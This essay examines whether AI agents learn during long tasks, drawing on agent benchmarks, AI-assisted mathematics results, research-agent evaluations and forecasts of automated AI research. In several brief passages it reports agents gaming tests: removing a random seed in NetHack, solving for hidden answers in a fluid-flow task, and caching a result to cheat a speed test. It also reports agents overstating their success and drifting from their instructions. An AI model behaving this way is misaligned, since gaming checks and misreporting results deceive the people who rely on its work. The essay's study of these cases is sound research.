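ByteDance's Seed research team collected a large set of learning curves for *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, office work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task, and up to 320. The agents worked for at least 12 hours. They could test their work locally or submit it to a separate judge, which ran hidden tests and returned scores or other feedback. The judge also scored the work at fixed intervals without showing the agents the results.

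Five models attempted each task three times. On single tasks, the curves were jagged, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far closely followed

*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘ/*t*)^β)

where *t* is the time elapsed, *S*ₘₐₓ is the ceiling that the score approaches, *t*ₘ is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β is how steeply the score rises. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of the run with a typical error of less than one point.

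Zhu and colleagues derive the formula from a theory of learning in which each solved part of a task helps the agent solve others. If *x* is the share of the attainable score that the agent has reached, its progress per unit of log time is β*x*(1 − *x*). Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to solve.

But the random guesser produces the same curve. Its expected best score after *n* attempts is 100/(1 + 1/*n*), which is the formula with β = 1 and *t*ₘ equal to the length of one attempt. The table compares Claude Opus 4.8's scores with those of a guesser that makes an attempt every 48 minutes and scores between 0 and 54.8. The 48-minute interval and the maximum of 54.8 make the curves meet at 2 and 12 hours.

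| Hours | Claude Opus 4.8 | Random guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 45.6 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 48.3 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 50.7 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.3 |

Opus 4.8 was not guessing at random, but the shape of its curve doesn't show this. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that several other S-shaped curves fit almost as well as their own formula. One is the Weibull curve, which they describe as the natural result of repeated sampling. Its typical error was 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for their formula.

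Luck was also a problem while the team was building the benchmark. An agent playing the game NetHack removed a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. The team revised or dropped the tasks where it found such tricks.

The restart experiment is much better evidence. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 worked either for 12 hours without a break or in six separate two-hour attempts, with only the best attempt counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1. Random guessing would have done equally well under both conditions, so the 6.9-point difference must come from something the agent kept from earlier in the run.

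The uninterrupted agents' advantage may not have come from knowledge they gained during the task. An agent that loses its work every two hours will get less done than one that keeps it, regardless of what either learns. The restarted agents also had to read the instructions and set up their tools six times.

### Unfinished work or understanding

Li and colleagues separated the effect of an agent's experience from the effect of its unfinished work. About halfway through a run, they copied the current solution and gave it to a fresh instance of the same model, after deleting the conversation, the notes and any comments in the code. The original agent continued as before. They then compared the next version each agent saved.

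Over 32 tasks, experience helped six of the seven models. Their average gains ranged from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0, a weaker model. Kimi-K2.7-Code lost 0.013 on average, mainly because it sometimes saved incomplete work that scored zero. Experience still helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10. The agents with experience avoided approaches that had already failed and reused settings they had tuned. When experience hurt, they usually stuck to a wrong conclusion or kept refining a solution that could not get much better.

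This is direct evidence of in-task learning, but the effect was small for the strongest model. Opus 4.7 may have known enough from training to find a good next step without its history. It may also have recovered the lessons by reading the code, since tuned settings remain there even when the agent no longer has a record of how it found them. On the other hand, part of the gain probably came from familiarity with the code, which a fresh agent would soon gain. The experiment stops at the next version, so it can't show how long the advantage would have lasted.

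A smaller EdgeBench experiment suggests that agents can do without their conversation history if they keep good files. On 14 tasks, a new agent took over at least every two hours, with the same workspace and its predecessor's progress file. GPT-5.5 scored 43.4 with handovers and 42.6 in ordinary continuous runs, while GPT-5.4 scored 27.6 with handovers and 26.1 without. Results varied a lot between tasks, so the averages show only that the handovers did no obvious harm.

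GPT-5.5 learned from feedback during a 12-hour run in which it had to reconstruct the published analysis of the first gravitational waves ever detected. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions, only 27 of which raised it by at least 0.1 points. The judge scored each part of the analysis separately. When broad changes stopped helping, the agent used these scores to identify its model of the two black holes' motion as the biggest weakness. Over the next hour, it raised that part's score from 64 to 89 in 17 submissions.

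The physics is famous, so GPT-5.5 probably knew it from training. But it couldn't have already known which part of its own reconstruction was wrong or which values would fix it. It found these by experiment, although the finished analysis was still weak in other parts.

An agent that receives frequent scores can also learn about the test instead of the subject. In an early version of a task about fluid flow, an agent treated the reported errors as equations and solved for the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions. It then submitted a table of those answers and got a perfect score of 1.000, while the best solution based on physics scored 0.165. This was both in-task learning, by the definition used earlier, and reward hacking.

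### Whether newer models learn faster

To compare model generations, Zhu and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, averaging 6.9 out of 100. They defined learning speed as the number of points a model gained in two hours. Learning speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

Eightfold growth in 221 days is three doublings, or one every 74 days. Zhu and colleagues report a doubling time of about three months because they fitted a line through the leading models instead of using only the first and last. At that pace, learning speed would have risen a little over fivefold in the same period. The eightfold figure is uncertain because the earliest model's gain was small. With a first score near 7 and a maximum of 100, an eightfold rise means that model gained at most about 12 points. If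 it gained five, one more point would have reduced the rise to less than sevenfold.

More frequent submissions don't explain the trend, since some newer models submitted no more often than older ones. Newer models improved their best score with a larger share of their submissions. This could mean they learned more from each result, but a model that makes fewer mistakes would show the same pattern. A faster model also gets more done in two hours.

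Models with equal first scores may also differ in knowledge that matters only in later attempts. Two programmers can both write a first version that barely runs, while only one of them knows the algorithm that the second version needs. That programmer will improve faster without being a better learner. Zhu and colleagues' selection controls only for knowledge that affects the first attempt. Researchers could control for the rest by giving every model the same guide to the relevant techniques before it starts.

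Three months is close to METR's 89-day doubling time for the horizons of models since 2024. This is consistent with better in-task learning lengthening the horizons, but broader training could be improving both.

### Starting again with only notes

An agent that replays a board game has no unfinished work to carry over, because each game starts from the beginning. Epoch AI's EBR-bench uses Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The agent repeatedly plays the opening part, which takes an experienced person two to four hours, and can complete up to 21 objectives. It has the rulebook and a list of cards, and can take notes. Only the last games count, so it can use the earlier ones to practice.

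Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) found no improvement in Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 over 30 games. All three stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives. Their main weakness was fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. An expert took about 0.6 fatigue per round, a random player took 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1. The models also experimented little, each using a single one of the 32 broad deck types in at least half of its practice games.

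The models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives when Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice. A later, more detailed guide helped more. Missing knowledge was therefore part of the problem, but the models also had trouble using what they were told.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored the previous year's GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they played better from the first game. Over part of the same period, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the longest time horizon METR measured more than tripled. Time horizons can evidently grow a lot without visible improvement in learning from repeated play. However, the early EBR-bench results came from only one to three runs per model, so they could have missed a small gain.

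In late July, Epoch AI began using a better control, described in its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. The control compares a run of ten games with a separate run of only two, in which the model must score as high as it can immediately. Each run is scored by the better of its last two games, so luck helps both equally. At first, the gains from practice were either negative or indistinguishable from zero.

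GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to a 7 October update summarized on the Epoch AI staff page of Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's researchers. The card lets a player bypass much of the game's fatigue and travel, and the best human player had used it too. Earlier models had also played the card, but none had found out how much it could do.

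Finding such a strategy takes insight, but a player might get it from reading the card list before the first game, so a perfect score doesn't show that practice helped. Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure how well models learn the whole game, not whether they can find one trick. Frontier models still scored above the median human on average after the ban.

Within five months, the benchmark's main finding had reversed, and models showed clear gains from practice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games than with two in one experimental setting, and other frontier models gained two or three. Most recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

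This is strong evidence of learning, because a model carries nothing from one game to the next except its notes and the summaries of its history. As with ARC-AGI-3, the newer models may have practiced on similar games in training, but they still had to learn this one. The comparison with humans is less exact because nobody can restart a person with no memory of the game, so Epoch AI measured human learning as the difference between a person's first two games and last two. People knew their first games wouldn't count, which may have made their improvement look larger.

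Slay the Spire, a card-based video game, is a useful contrast because players have published many guides to it. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) presents Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark, on which the best models win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to beat the game at all, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

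Differences in training coverage alone can't explain why models did well at this game and badly at Earthborne Rangers, because guides to this game were already online when models could barely win it. Newer models must have become better at using such knowledge, had more practice on similar games, or made fewer mistakes. SpireClimb's win rates also compare different models, not the same model before and after practice, so they provide little evidence for or against learning.

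*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), another game benchmark, gave models an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft and let them choose how much to practice. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against strong opponents. Practice may have helped, but better models may also have been more likely to seek it out.

### Carrying lessons to related problems

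People at work usually do a series of related tasks rather than repeat the same one, and what they learn from the first should help with the tenth. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six series of problems in areas such as software, sales forecasting and poker. Each series has hidden regularities that agents can't have learned in training. (This benchmark is separate from *CL-bench*, which tests learning from a supplied text.)

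In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a product-review database whose tables have cryptic names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses. An agent that remembers the database's quirks should soon need only a few queries per question. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

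Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its history and once starting fresh on every problem. The gain from experience is the difference between the two scores, divided by the room for improvement:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 20 out of 100 without its history and 40 with it has a gain of 25%. Keeping the full history worked better than most attempts to select what mattered. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained 25.4%. With a notepad instead, the same model gained 18.2%. The most expensive system, which used GPT-5.4 and maintained a playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6%.

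Gains varied widely across the six series. Sonnet 4.6 improved clearly in sales forecasting and in a radio-monitoring task, where much of the work is remembering transmitters that have gone silent. It improved little in poker, epidemiology or the software series, where the hidden regularity is the layout of a codebase. In the database series, systems often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. These models all predate June 2026, so newer ones may do much better, as they have on EBR-bench.

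Li and colleagues tested a harder kind of transfer, from one research task to another. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from a task it had completed, then attempted 19 others with and without such lessons. With the lessons, the average score rose by 0.093 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.063 for GPT-5.5, hardly changed for Opus 4.7, and fell by 0.017 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

DeepSeek's lessons were mostly about good working habits, such as checking the task's constraints and undoing changes that fail. Without the lessons, 13 of its 57 runs scored zero, and with them none did. An average score of 0.41 on those 13 runs would account for the whole gain. The lessons may have made the model more careful without teaching it much about the tasks. An engineer could have put the same advice in the original instructions.

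More specific lessons were riskier. Opus 4.7 had learned to save results for reuse and spent six rounds applying this to inputs that rarely repeated. Gemini had learned to cheat on a speed test by computing a result during the warm-up and returning the stored copy once timing began. This raised its best score on that task by 0.62 without making the program any faster. Without this false gain, its average best-of-three score across the 19 tasks would have fallen by 0.03 instead of staying about level.

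### Why the results differ

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved for 12 hours on EdgeBench, but neither improved over 30 games on EBR-bench. Both results appeared in July 2026, so the difference comes from the tests, not from different generations of models.

| Test | What the agent keeps | Feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeBench | Unfinished work, files and history | The judge's response to each submission | Best so far |
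| EBR-bench | Notes and summaries | Events in the game, with objectives the agent must discover | Better of the last two games |
| Continual Learning Bench | Full history or notes, depending on the system | After each problem | Gain over starting fresh |
| Lessons in *Beyond Final Scores* | One file about a different task | Results of experiments on the new task | Average of three runs |

The difference in scoring rules alone could make EdgeBench's curve rise and EBR-bench's stay flat. Under EdgeBench's rule, the random guesser from earlier would rise from 50 after one attempt to 90 after nine, while under EBR-bench's rule it would average 67 no matter how long it had practiced.

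Feedback also affects how much an agent learns. The gravitational-wave agent received more than 200 scores that showed which part of its work was weak. A game of Earthborne Rangers contains hundreds of choices, and a player who does badly has to work out which of them caused the poor result. If an agent learns a fixed amount from each clear result, it will learn far more per hour on EdgeBench than in Earthborne Rangers.

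The tests also require different uses of memory. An improvement saved in a working program lasts even if the agent doesn't understand why it works, but in a new game the agent needs a lesson it can state and apply. An outside audit of EBR-bench in July found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. Keeping more history doesn't always raise scores. On EdgeBench, Opus 4.8 scored 4 to 6 points higher with a context of a million tokens than with 200,000, but on EBR-bench it scored 3.4 percentage points lower when it could keep more history before summarizing it.

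METR's tasks are closer to EdgeBench in this respect. An agent works on one problem, keeps its files, and can usually check its progress by running the code. Skill at improving a single piece of work could therefore have contributed to the rise in time horizons from the start. Learning that persists after a fresh start probably contributed little before mid-2026, because METR's runs don't reward it and no sign of it appeared on EBR-bench until later that year.

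An agent can also learn during a task while recombining pretrained knowledge. Li and colleagues classified 252 solutions, the best from each model on each task. The largest group, 111 solutions, added several established techniques to a standard approach. Only three of the 252 contained an approach that the reviewers accepted as new. The agents knew most of the techniques before they started, and during the run they mostly learned which ones worked on the problem.

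## Whether recombining known techniques yields new research

A model with broad enough training could automate much of human research if most of that research consists of new combinations of known methods, as the agents' solutions did in Li and colleagues' study. But if important results usually need concepts that nobody has written down yet, broader training will help only up to a point.

Recombining known techniques can be harder than the word "recombination" suggests. Suppose a field has 1,000 known techniques and a problem needs four of them. There are about 41 billion sets of four, and the solver still has to make the right set fit together. A model can't try them all, so it has to judge well which sets are promising or learn from its failed attempts. We therefore can't tell how a model found a result just from seeing that it combines known techniques.

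Mathematics provides the strongest test, because a model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. The exception is a problem that people wrongly believe is open. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains online. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", but some had been solved years earlier and the solutions had gone unnoticed.

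### The open problems of 2026

Bloom wondered whether modern techniques unknown to Erdős could solve many of the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones. The coverage explanation suggests a similar pattern for AI. A model with knowledge of every published technique should do well on problems that few people with the right background have tried, then stall on the rest.

Early in the year, the evidence was consistent with such a limit. In February, eleven mathematicians set the First Proof challenge, ten small theorems of the kind they might give a talented graduate student. They aimed for problems that needed some originality and not just "a mash-up of standard techniques". Scientific American reported that no model came close to solving all ten.

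By December, AI had helped to solve many of the best-known problems in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with internal Claude models.

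Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found almost the same share for AI, 21%, among the 372 problems on which OpenAI published results on 6 October. These figures weaken the objection that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which disprove general claims and which a computer can sometimes find by searching through many candidates.

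Models are therefore doing more than solving neglected problems or searching for exceptions. This doesn't show that they invent new concepts, because a general proof can also combine known techniques. How often papers mention a problem measures how much attention it has had, not how much new theory it needs. Some famous problems may have stayed open because no one knew both of the distant fields whose tools would solve them.

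OpenAI's failures might be better evidence about the limits of recombination than its successes are. The company gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. The model fully solved 63% of those 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The other 3,600 or so may include the problems that need new concepts, or they may only need more computing power, since the average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. It is hard for outsiders to tell because OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the attempts for only ten results.

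### Familiar tools in distant fields

Some mathematicians recognized their own methods in the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes his trick of replacing a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behavior of changing systems. The trick and two papers based on it appear in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative", but also repeats the common saying that mathematicians apply the same few tricks again and again. If that is true, the model worked much as mathematicians do, but with far more tricks to choose from.

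Another of the October results was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where the zeta function equals zero. The proof ruled out zeros in a quarter of the region where they might still have been. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers with given properties. The number theorist Frank Calegari said no one had imagined proving such a strong result without proving the full hypothesis, so a combination that sounds modest can evidently lead to something experts thought out of reach.

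The third case extends a result known since 1970, that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians couldn't extend this to fractions because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions by the right kind of formula. The model's 62-page proof takes a different route that doesn't need such a definition. It also depends on two other new results from the same release, so some of what it builds on was not in any training data. If the model itself carried those results forward, this would be a form of continual learning, but OpenAI's staff may have supplied them.

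In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) refers to "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers but notes that mathematicians have yet to understand them. Judgments about the proofs' originality may change as mathematicians' understanding improves.

### One proof in detail

Two experts have explained one AI discovery in enough detail to separate its old parts from its new ones. The discovery concerns two standard problems in computer science. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Checking every triple takes about *n*³ steps, and the method students learn takes about *n*². The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, which takes about *n*³ steps.

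Researchers had come to believe that no algorithm could lower these exponents. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a two-year-old note on why they believed this. The first reason was that many people had tried and failed, though the note includes the caveat that this is not mathematical evidence.

Claude refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a simplified and strengthened version of its algorithm, with running times of about *n*^1.9992 for 3SUM and *n*^2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the 3SUM exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would save only about 1% of the steps, and the method's overhead is enormous. The result matters because many other supposed limits on algorithms rested on these two hypotheses.

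Claude's algorithm turns both problems into one about matrices. Take a matrix *X* with *N* rows and *D* columns and a matrix *Y* with *D* rows and *N* columns, where *D* is much smaller than *N*. Their product *XY* has *N*² entries, but the algorithm needs only *N*²/√*D* of them. Computing each one directly takes *D* multiplications, or *N*²√*D* in total. The best known method for computing the whole product takes slightly more than *N*² steps. Claude's algorithm takes fewer than *N*², which is less than an ordinary program would need to write down the full product.

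| Part of the algorithm | Origin |
|---|---|
| Turning 3SUM and APSP into a problem about triangles in networks, and so into the matrix problem | Published reductions |
| Multiplying matrices by applying a small identity over and over | Strassen, 1969 |
| An identity that computes two small matrix products with ten multiplications | Schönhage, 1981 |
| Using that identity on long, thin matrices | Coppersmith, 1982 |
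| Skipping every multiplication that no wanted entry needs, and showing that few remain | New |

Researchers had designed the reductions as evidence that the triangle problem was hard, since a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for 3SUM and APSP. Once Claude had a fast algorithm for a suitable version of the triangle problem, it could use the same reductions to solve the other two.

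Applying the identity repeatedly creates a branching tree of smaller problems that ends in single multiplications, and the method skips the multiplications it doesn't need. When *D* is 64, one wanted entry still depends on 1,000 of these multiplications, while computing it directly takes only 64. The method saves work overall because many entries share the same multiplications, and the new part of the proof shows that they share enough.

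Two human experts, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, had come close with similar approaches that used other identities, including a well-known one from 1990. Most known identities lack the structure that makes the sharing work. Claude chose a 45-year-old identity and added a counting argument. Someone looking for new concepts would consider this a small addition, but it overturned two central assumptions of the field.

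Finding the algorithm also involved in-task learning. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude, as an internal research model, to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. In a session of 16 million output tokens without human input, it instead found a fast algorithm for typical inputs and then one for all inputs. No published source contained the first algorithm, and Claude evidently built on it to reach the second. Claude also devised its own version of one reduction, which a model that only retrieved known results would have had no reason to do. Alman and Vassilevska Williams replaced that version with published reductions.

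Other researchers soon built on the result. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not extend it to *k*-SUM, which asks whether *k* numbers in a list add up to zero, when *k* is four or more. By 17 November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, had refuted the corresponding hypothesis for every odd *k* and found a different algorithm for 3SUM.

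### Six days on an unpublished question

Mathematics is a favorable case for AI because a proof is either correct or not. In most AI research, the criteria for success are less clear. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on such work with what they call shadow evaluations. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked each paper's authors to state its main research question. An agent then had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the question and write its own paper, which the original authors reviewed.

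Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. They completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions, and the authors firmly rejected both papers. The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. The descriptions in the table come from the accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

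| Failure | What the agents did | Is it a failure of learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgment about the bar for publishable research | Proposed directions that impressed the experts, then dropped them after tests on low-quality or synthetic data | Partly, since they drew firm conclusions from weak evidence |
| Uncreative responses to flaws in the research design | Added caveats when AI reviews raised many of the problems that the experts later found | Yes, unless they had no better idea to try |
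| Ineffective backtracking from dead ends | Gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never changed approach fundamentally after that | Yes |
| Poor awareness of resources | Stopped with more than half the budget for model use unspent and hours remaining | No, since they could check both |
| Instruction drift | Ignored rules about time for exploration, frequency of reviews and length of the paper | No, since the rules were in their instructions |

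Gaps in the agents' knowledge of techniques explain little of their difficulty. They could build what they needed and had some good ideas at the start, but they struggled mainly with deciding which results to believe and what to do after a setback.

Kirgis and colleagues disagreed about the cause. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought they had committed to early beliefs and couldn't use feedback. An agent that can't think of alternatives may need broader training or new concepts, but one that ignores good criticism has a problem with in-task learning. The logs seem to fit the second view better, since the agents had proposed more promising directions than the ones they pursued.

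Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach because they had spent months on it. A human team with the same six days might have failed too, so a comparison group would help. The lead researchers are known skeptics of explosive AI progress, though they recruited coauthors with other views and published the logs and reviews.

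One reader of the essay objected that planning, budgeting and deciding when to seek a review depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. A second model with a different scaffold failed in the same ways, so a fault in one scaffold is unlikely to explain the failures. Scaffolds in general may still support research poorly.

### Trying to match one innovation

Epoch AI's InnovationEval removes some of the subjectivity by giving agents a numerical target. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first version, which tests whether a model can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper the model has never seen. That technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Agents could succeed with any new method that had the same benefit, even if it wasn't SDPO.

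Recent frontier models achieved at most 15% of SDPO's gains, even though the agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. If SDPO had raised a score from 50 to 60, the best agent would have reached 51.5. The summary's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", suggests that agents also overstated their success.

This result complicates the idea that AI does well wherever a computer can check the answer. The agents could measure how well each method worked and were allowed to combine known training techniques, yet they fell far short of SDPO. But SDPO is a single target, and Epoch AI calls the results early. Testing agents on twenty innovations would show whether 15% is typical.

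### Why mathematics came first

A valid proof settles whether a mathematical claim is true. OpenAI supplied complete proofs for 42% of its October problems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Measuring the effect of a training method takes longer than checking a proof and gives a less certain answer, since a good idea can fail on a small model or poor data, and a bad one can succeed by luck.

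Even a fairly reliable test can lead a researcher to choose the wrong idea. Suppose an agent has 20 ideas, one of which works. If the test is correct 80% of the time, about four bad ideas will also pass, and an agent that picks at random among the ideas that pass will choose the good one only about 20% of the time. Running each test three times and taking the majority result would raise this to about 38%. The shadow agents did roughly the opposite, abandoning promising directions after weak tests and finishing early.

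Reliable checking also keeps the cost of failed attempts low. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's results cost $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the whole effort cost about $1,000 to $11,000 per published result. A computer can discard most bad proofs, but experts would have to read 4,000 machine-learning papers or repeat their experiments to find the good tenth.

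The contrast also looks larger because the tasks were chosen differently. A system that solved 9% of the projects it attempted would look impressive across 4,000 projects, but about three times in four it would fail all three projects in the shadow evaluations and InnovationEval. The comparison is still unfavorable to the agents in one respect, because human researchers had already completed those three projects, while many of the mathematical problems had gone unsolved for decades.

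Mathematicians had also done part of the work by deciding which problems were worth solving. In Proofs and Prompts' collection, Nicholas Williams points out that part of their job is working out what the good conjectures should be. OpenAI's model began with a list of such problems. A researcher facing an open-ended question has to find a version that is both answerable and interesting. METR has only recently added a few tasks that call for judgment. Claude's 3SUM result is a partial exception, because the model went well beyond its assignment to pursue a much more important question. But the assignment depended on a closely related problem being hard, so the more important question was close to the one the model was given.

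Finally, the studies tested models of different ages. The shadow evaluations date from July 2026, when frontier models still showed no benefit from practice on EBR-bench. The mathematical results came mostly from later models, some of them unreleased. InnovationEval appeared on 9 October, too early to include the models released in November. Newer models may therefore already be better at using criticism, just as they turned out to be better at learning from repeated games. There is less reason to expect the same improvement in choosing research questions, because developers can't easily score those choices during training.

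## What this means for forecasts of automated AI research

To predict from time horizons when AI research will be automated, forecasters extend the trend, choose a horizon at which they would call research automated, and allow for the difference between benchmark tasks and a laboratory's real work. The reason horizons have risen matters at each step, because forecasters have to assume that the same cause will continue to operate and that it also helps with research.

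### One extrapolation and four thresholds

Suppose the best 50% time horizon was 40 hours in mid-September 2026, in line with the work week that The Information reported for GPT-6 Astra. If *H*₀ is the starting horizon, *d* the doubling time and *H*₁ the threshold, then

wait = *d* × log₂(*H*₁ / *H*₀)

A work year is about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times the starting horizon, or 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, reaching it would take about 20 months, until May 2028. The table also includes other thresholds and the original seven-month doubling time.

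| Threshold | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at seven months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 2.1 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| One work year | 5.6 | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| Three work years | 7.2 | November 2028 | December 2030 |
| Ten work years | 9.0 | May 2029 | December 2031 |

The choice of threshold moves the date by two years at the fast rate and four at the slow one. If the starting point is off by a factor of 2.3, which ErnestScribbler considered possible, the date moves by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the fast rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, so a forecaster who wants 80% success at the same task length has to add two doublings, or about seven months at the same rate.

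Forecasters have no measurement that establishes which threshold is right. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, cut the 80% horizon it required for automated coding from three years to one. At the doubling times it was using, 4 and 4.5 months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by six or seven months.

The doubling time may also shrink with each doubling. Some forecasters expect this because an AI that could do everything people can do would have an unlimited horizon. In a discussion of *Measuring AI ability to complete long tasks*, a METR researcher who worked on the paper said the team had left such a trend out as too speculative, asking "does it speed up by 10% per doubling or 20%?" If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon reaches one year after 16 months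 and becomes infinite after 36. At 20%, it reaches one year after 13 months and becomes infinite after 18.

If broader training coverage caused the rise in time horizons, the doubling time depends on how fast developers can produce training material, and the trend should hold best for tasks that a program can score. No horizon on those tasks, however long, would guarantee that a model can do research, because research depends on facts nobody knew when the model was trained. If in-task learning caused the rise, a horizon of weeks or months might be enough for research, because an agent could learn what it didn't know as it worked. If better execution caused the rise, models could automate long stretches of engineering, but people would still have to choose the experiments.

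The pattern of recent speed-ups fits the coverage explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It reports none on WeirdML, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Models work on WeirdML without outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

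### Splitting a long project into short ones

The highest thresholds in the table may be unnecessary. Cotra argues that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people can share a month-long project if someone writes a design document and breaks the work into tickets, but they can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on everything before it. Most software projects that take many months may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

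In the extreme version of this argument, agents that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Manager agents would divide up the work, other agents would do the pieces, and all of them would keep records good enough that no agent needed to understand the whole project. The threshold would then stay at 80 hours regardless of the project's size. Cotra's colleague Tom suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to complete it, which would also reduce the measured length of many of the longest tasks.

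Long in-task learning would matter much less in such a system. An agent that learned nothing during its two weeks could still do its part of the work if training had covered the techniques, and each agent would pass new facts about the project to the next through the records. The system as a whole would still do a form of continual learning through these records.

Splitting a project into shorter pieces lowers the horizon an agent needs but makes dependable checks essential. A work year contains 25 pieces of 80 hours. If an agent completes each with 80% probability and nobody notices the failures, all 25 will be right only 0.4% of the time. If a check catches every failure and another agent redoes the piece, the project takes about 31 attempts to finish. Software has tests to catch failures, but in research a wrong conclusion in the third week can pass for a finding, and the next ten pieces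 may build on it.

Cotra thinks the extreme version probably won't fully work, because people benefit a lot from a sense of the bigger picture that the tickets don't capture, even on carefully documented projects. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that sense might itself be a two-month task. On the fast trend above, AI reaches a two-month horizon after 11 months and a six-month horizon after 17. Splitting the project would then let AI do it about half a year sooner, which is useful, but long horizons would still matter a lot.

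Cotra also mentions a possible exception, the mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year. Research in which each experiment depends on the last is more like this than like building a checkout page. But a problem that takes a person a year doesn't have to take an AI long, as OpenAI's October results in mathematics showed. Splitting the work into smaller tasks is more likely to succeed for the engineering side of AI research, where models are already strong.

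### Work that no program can score

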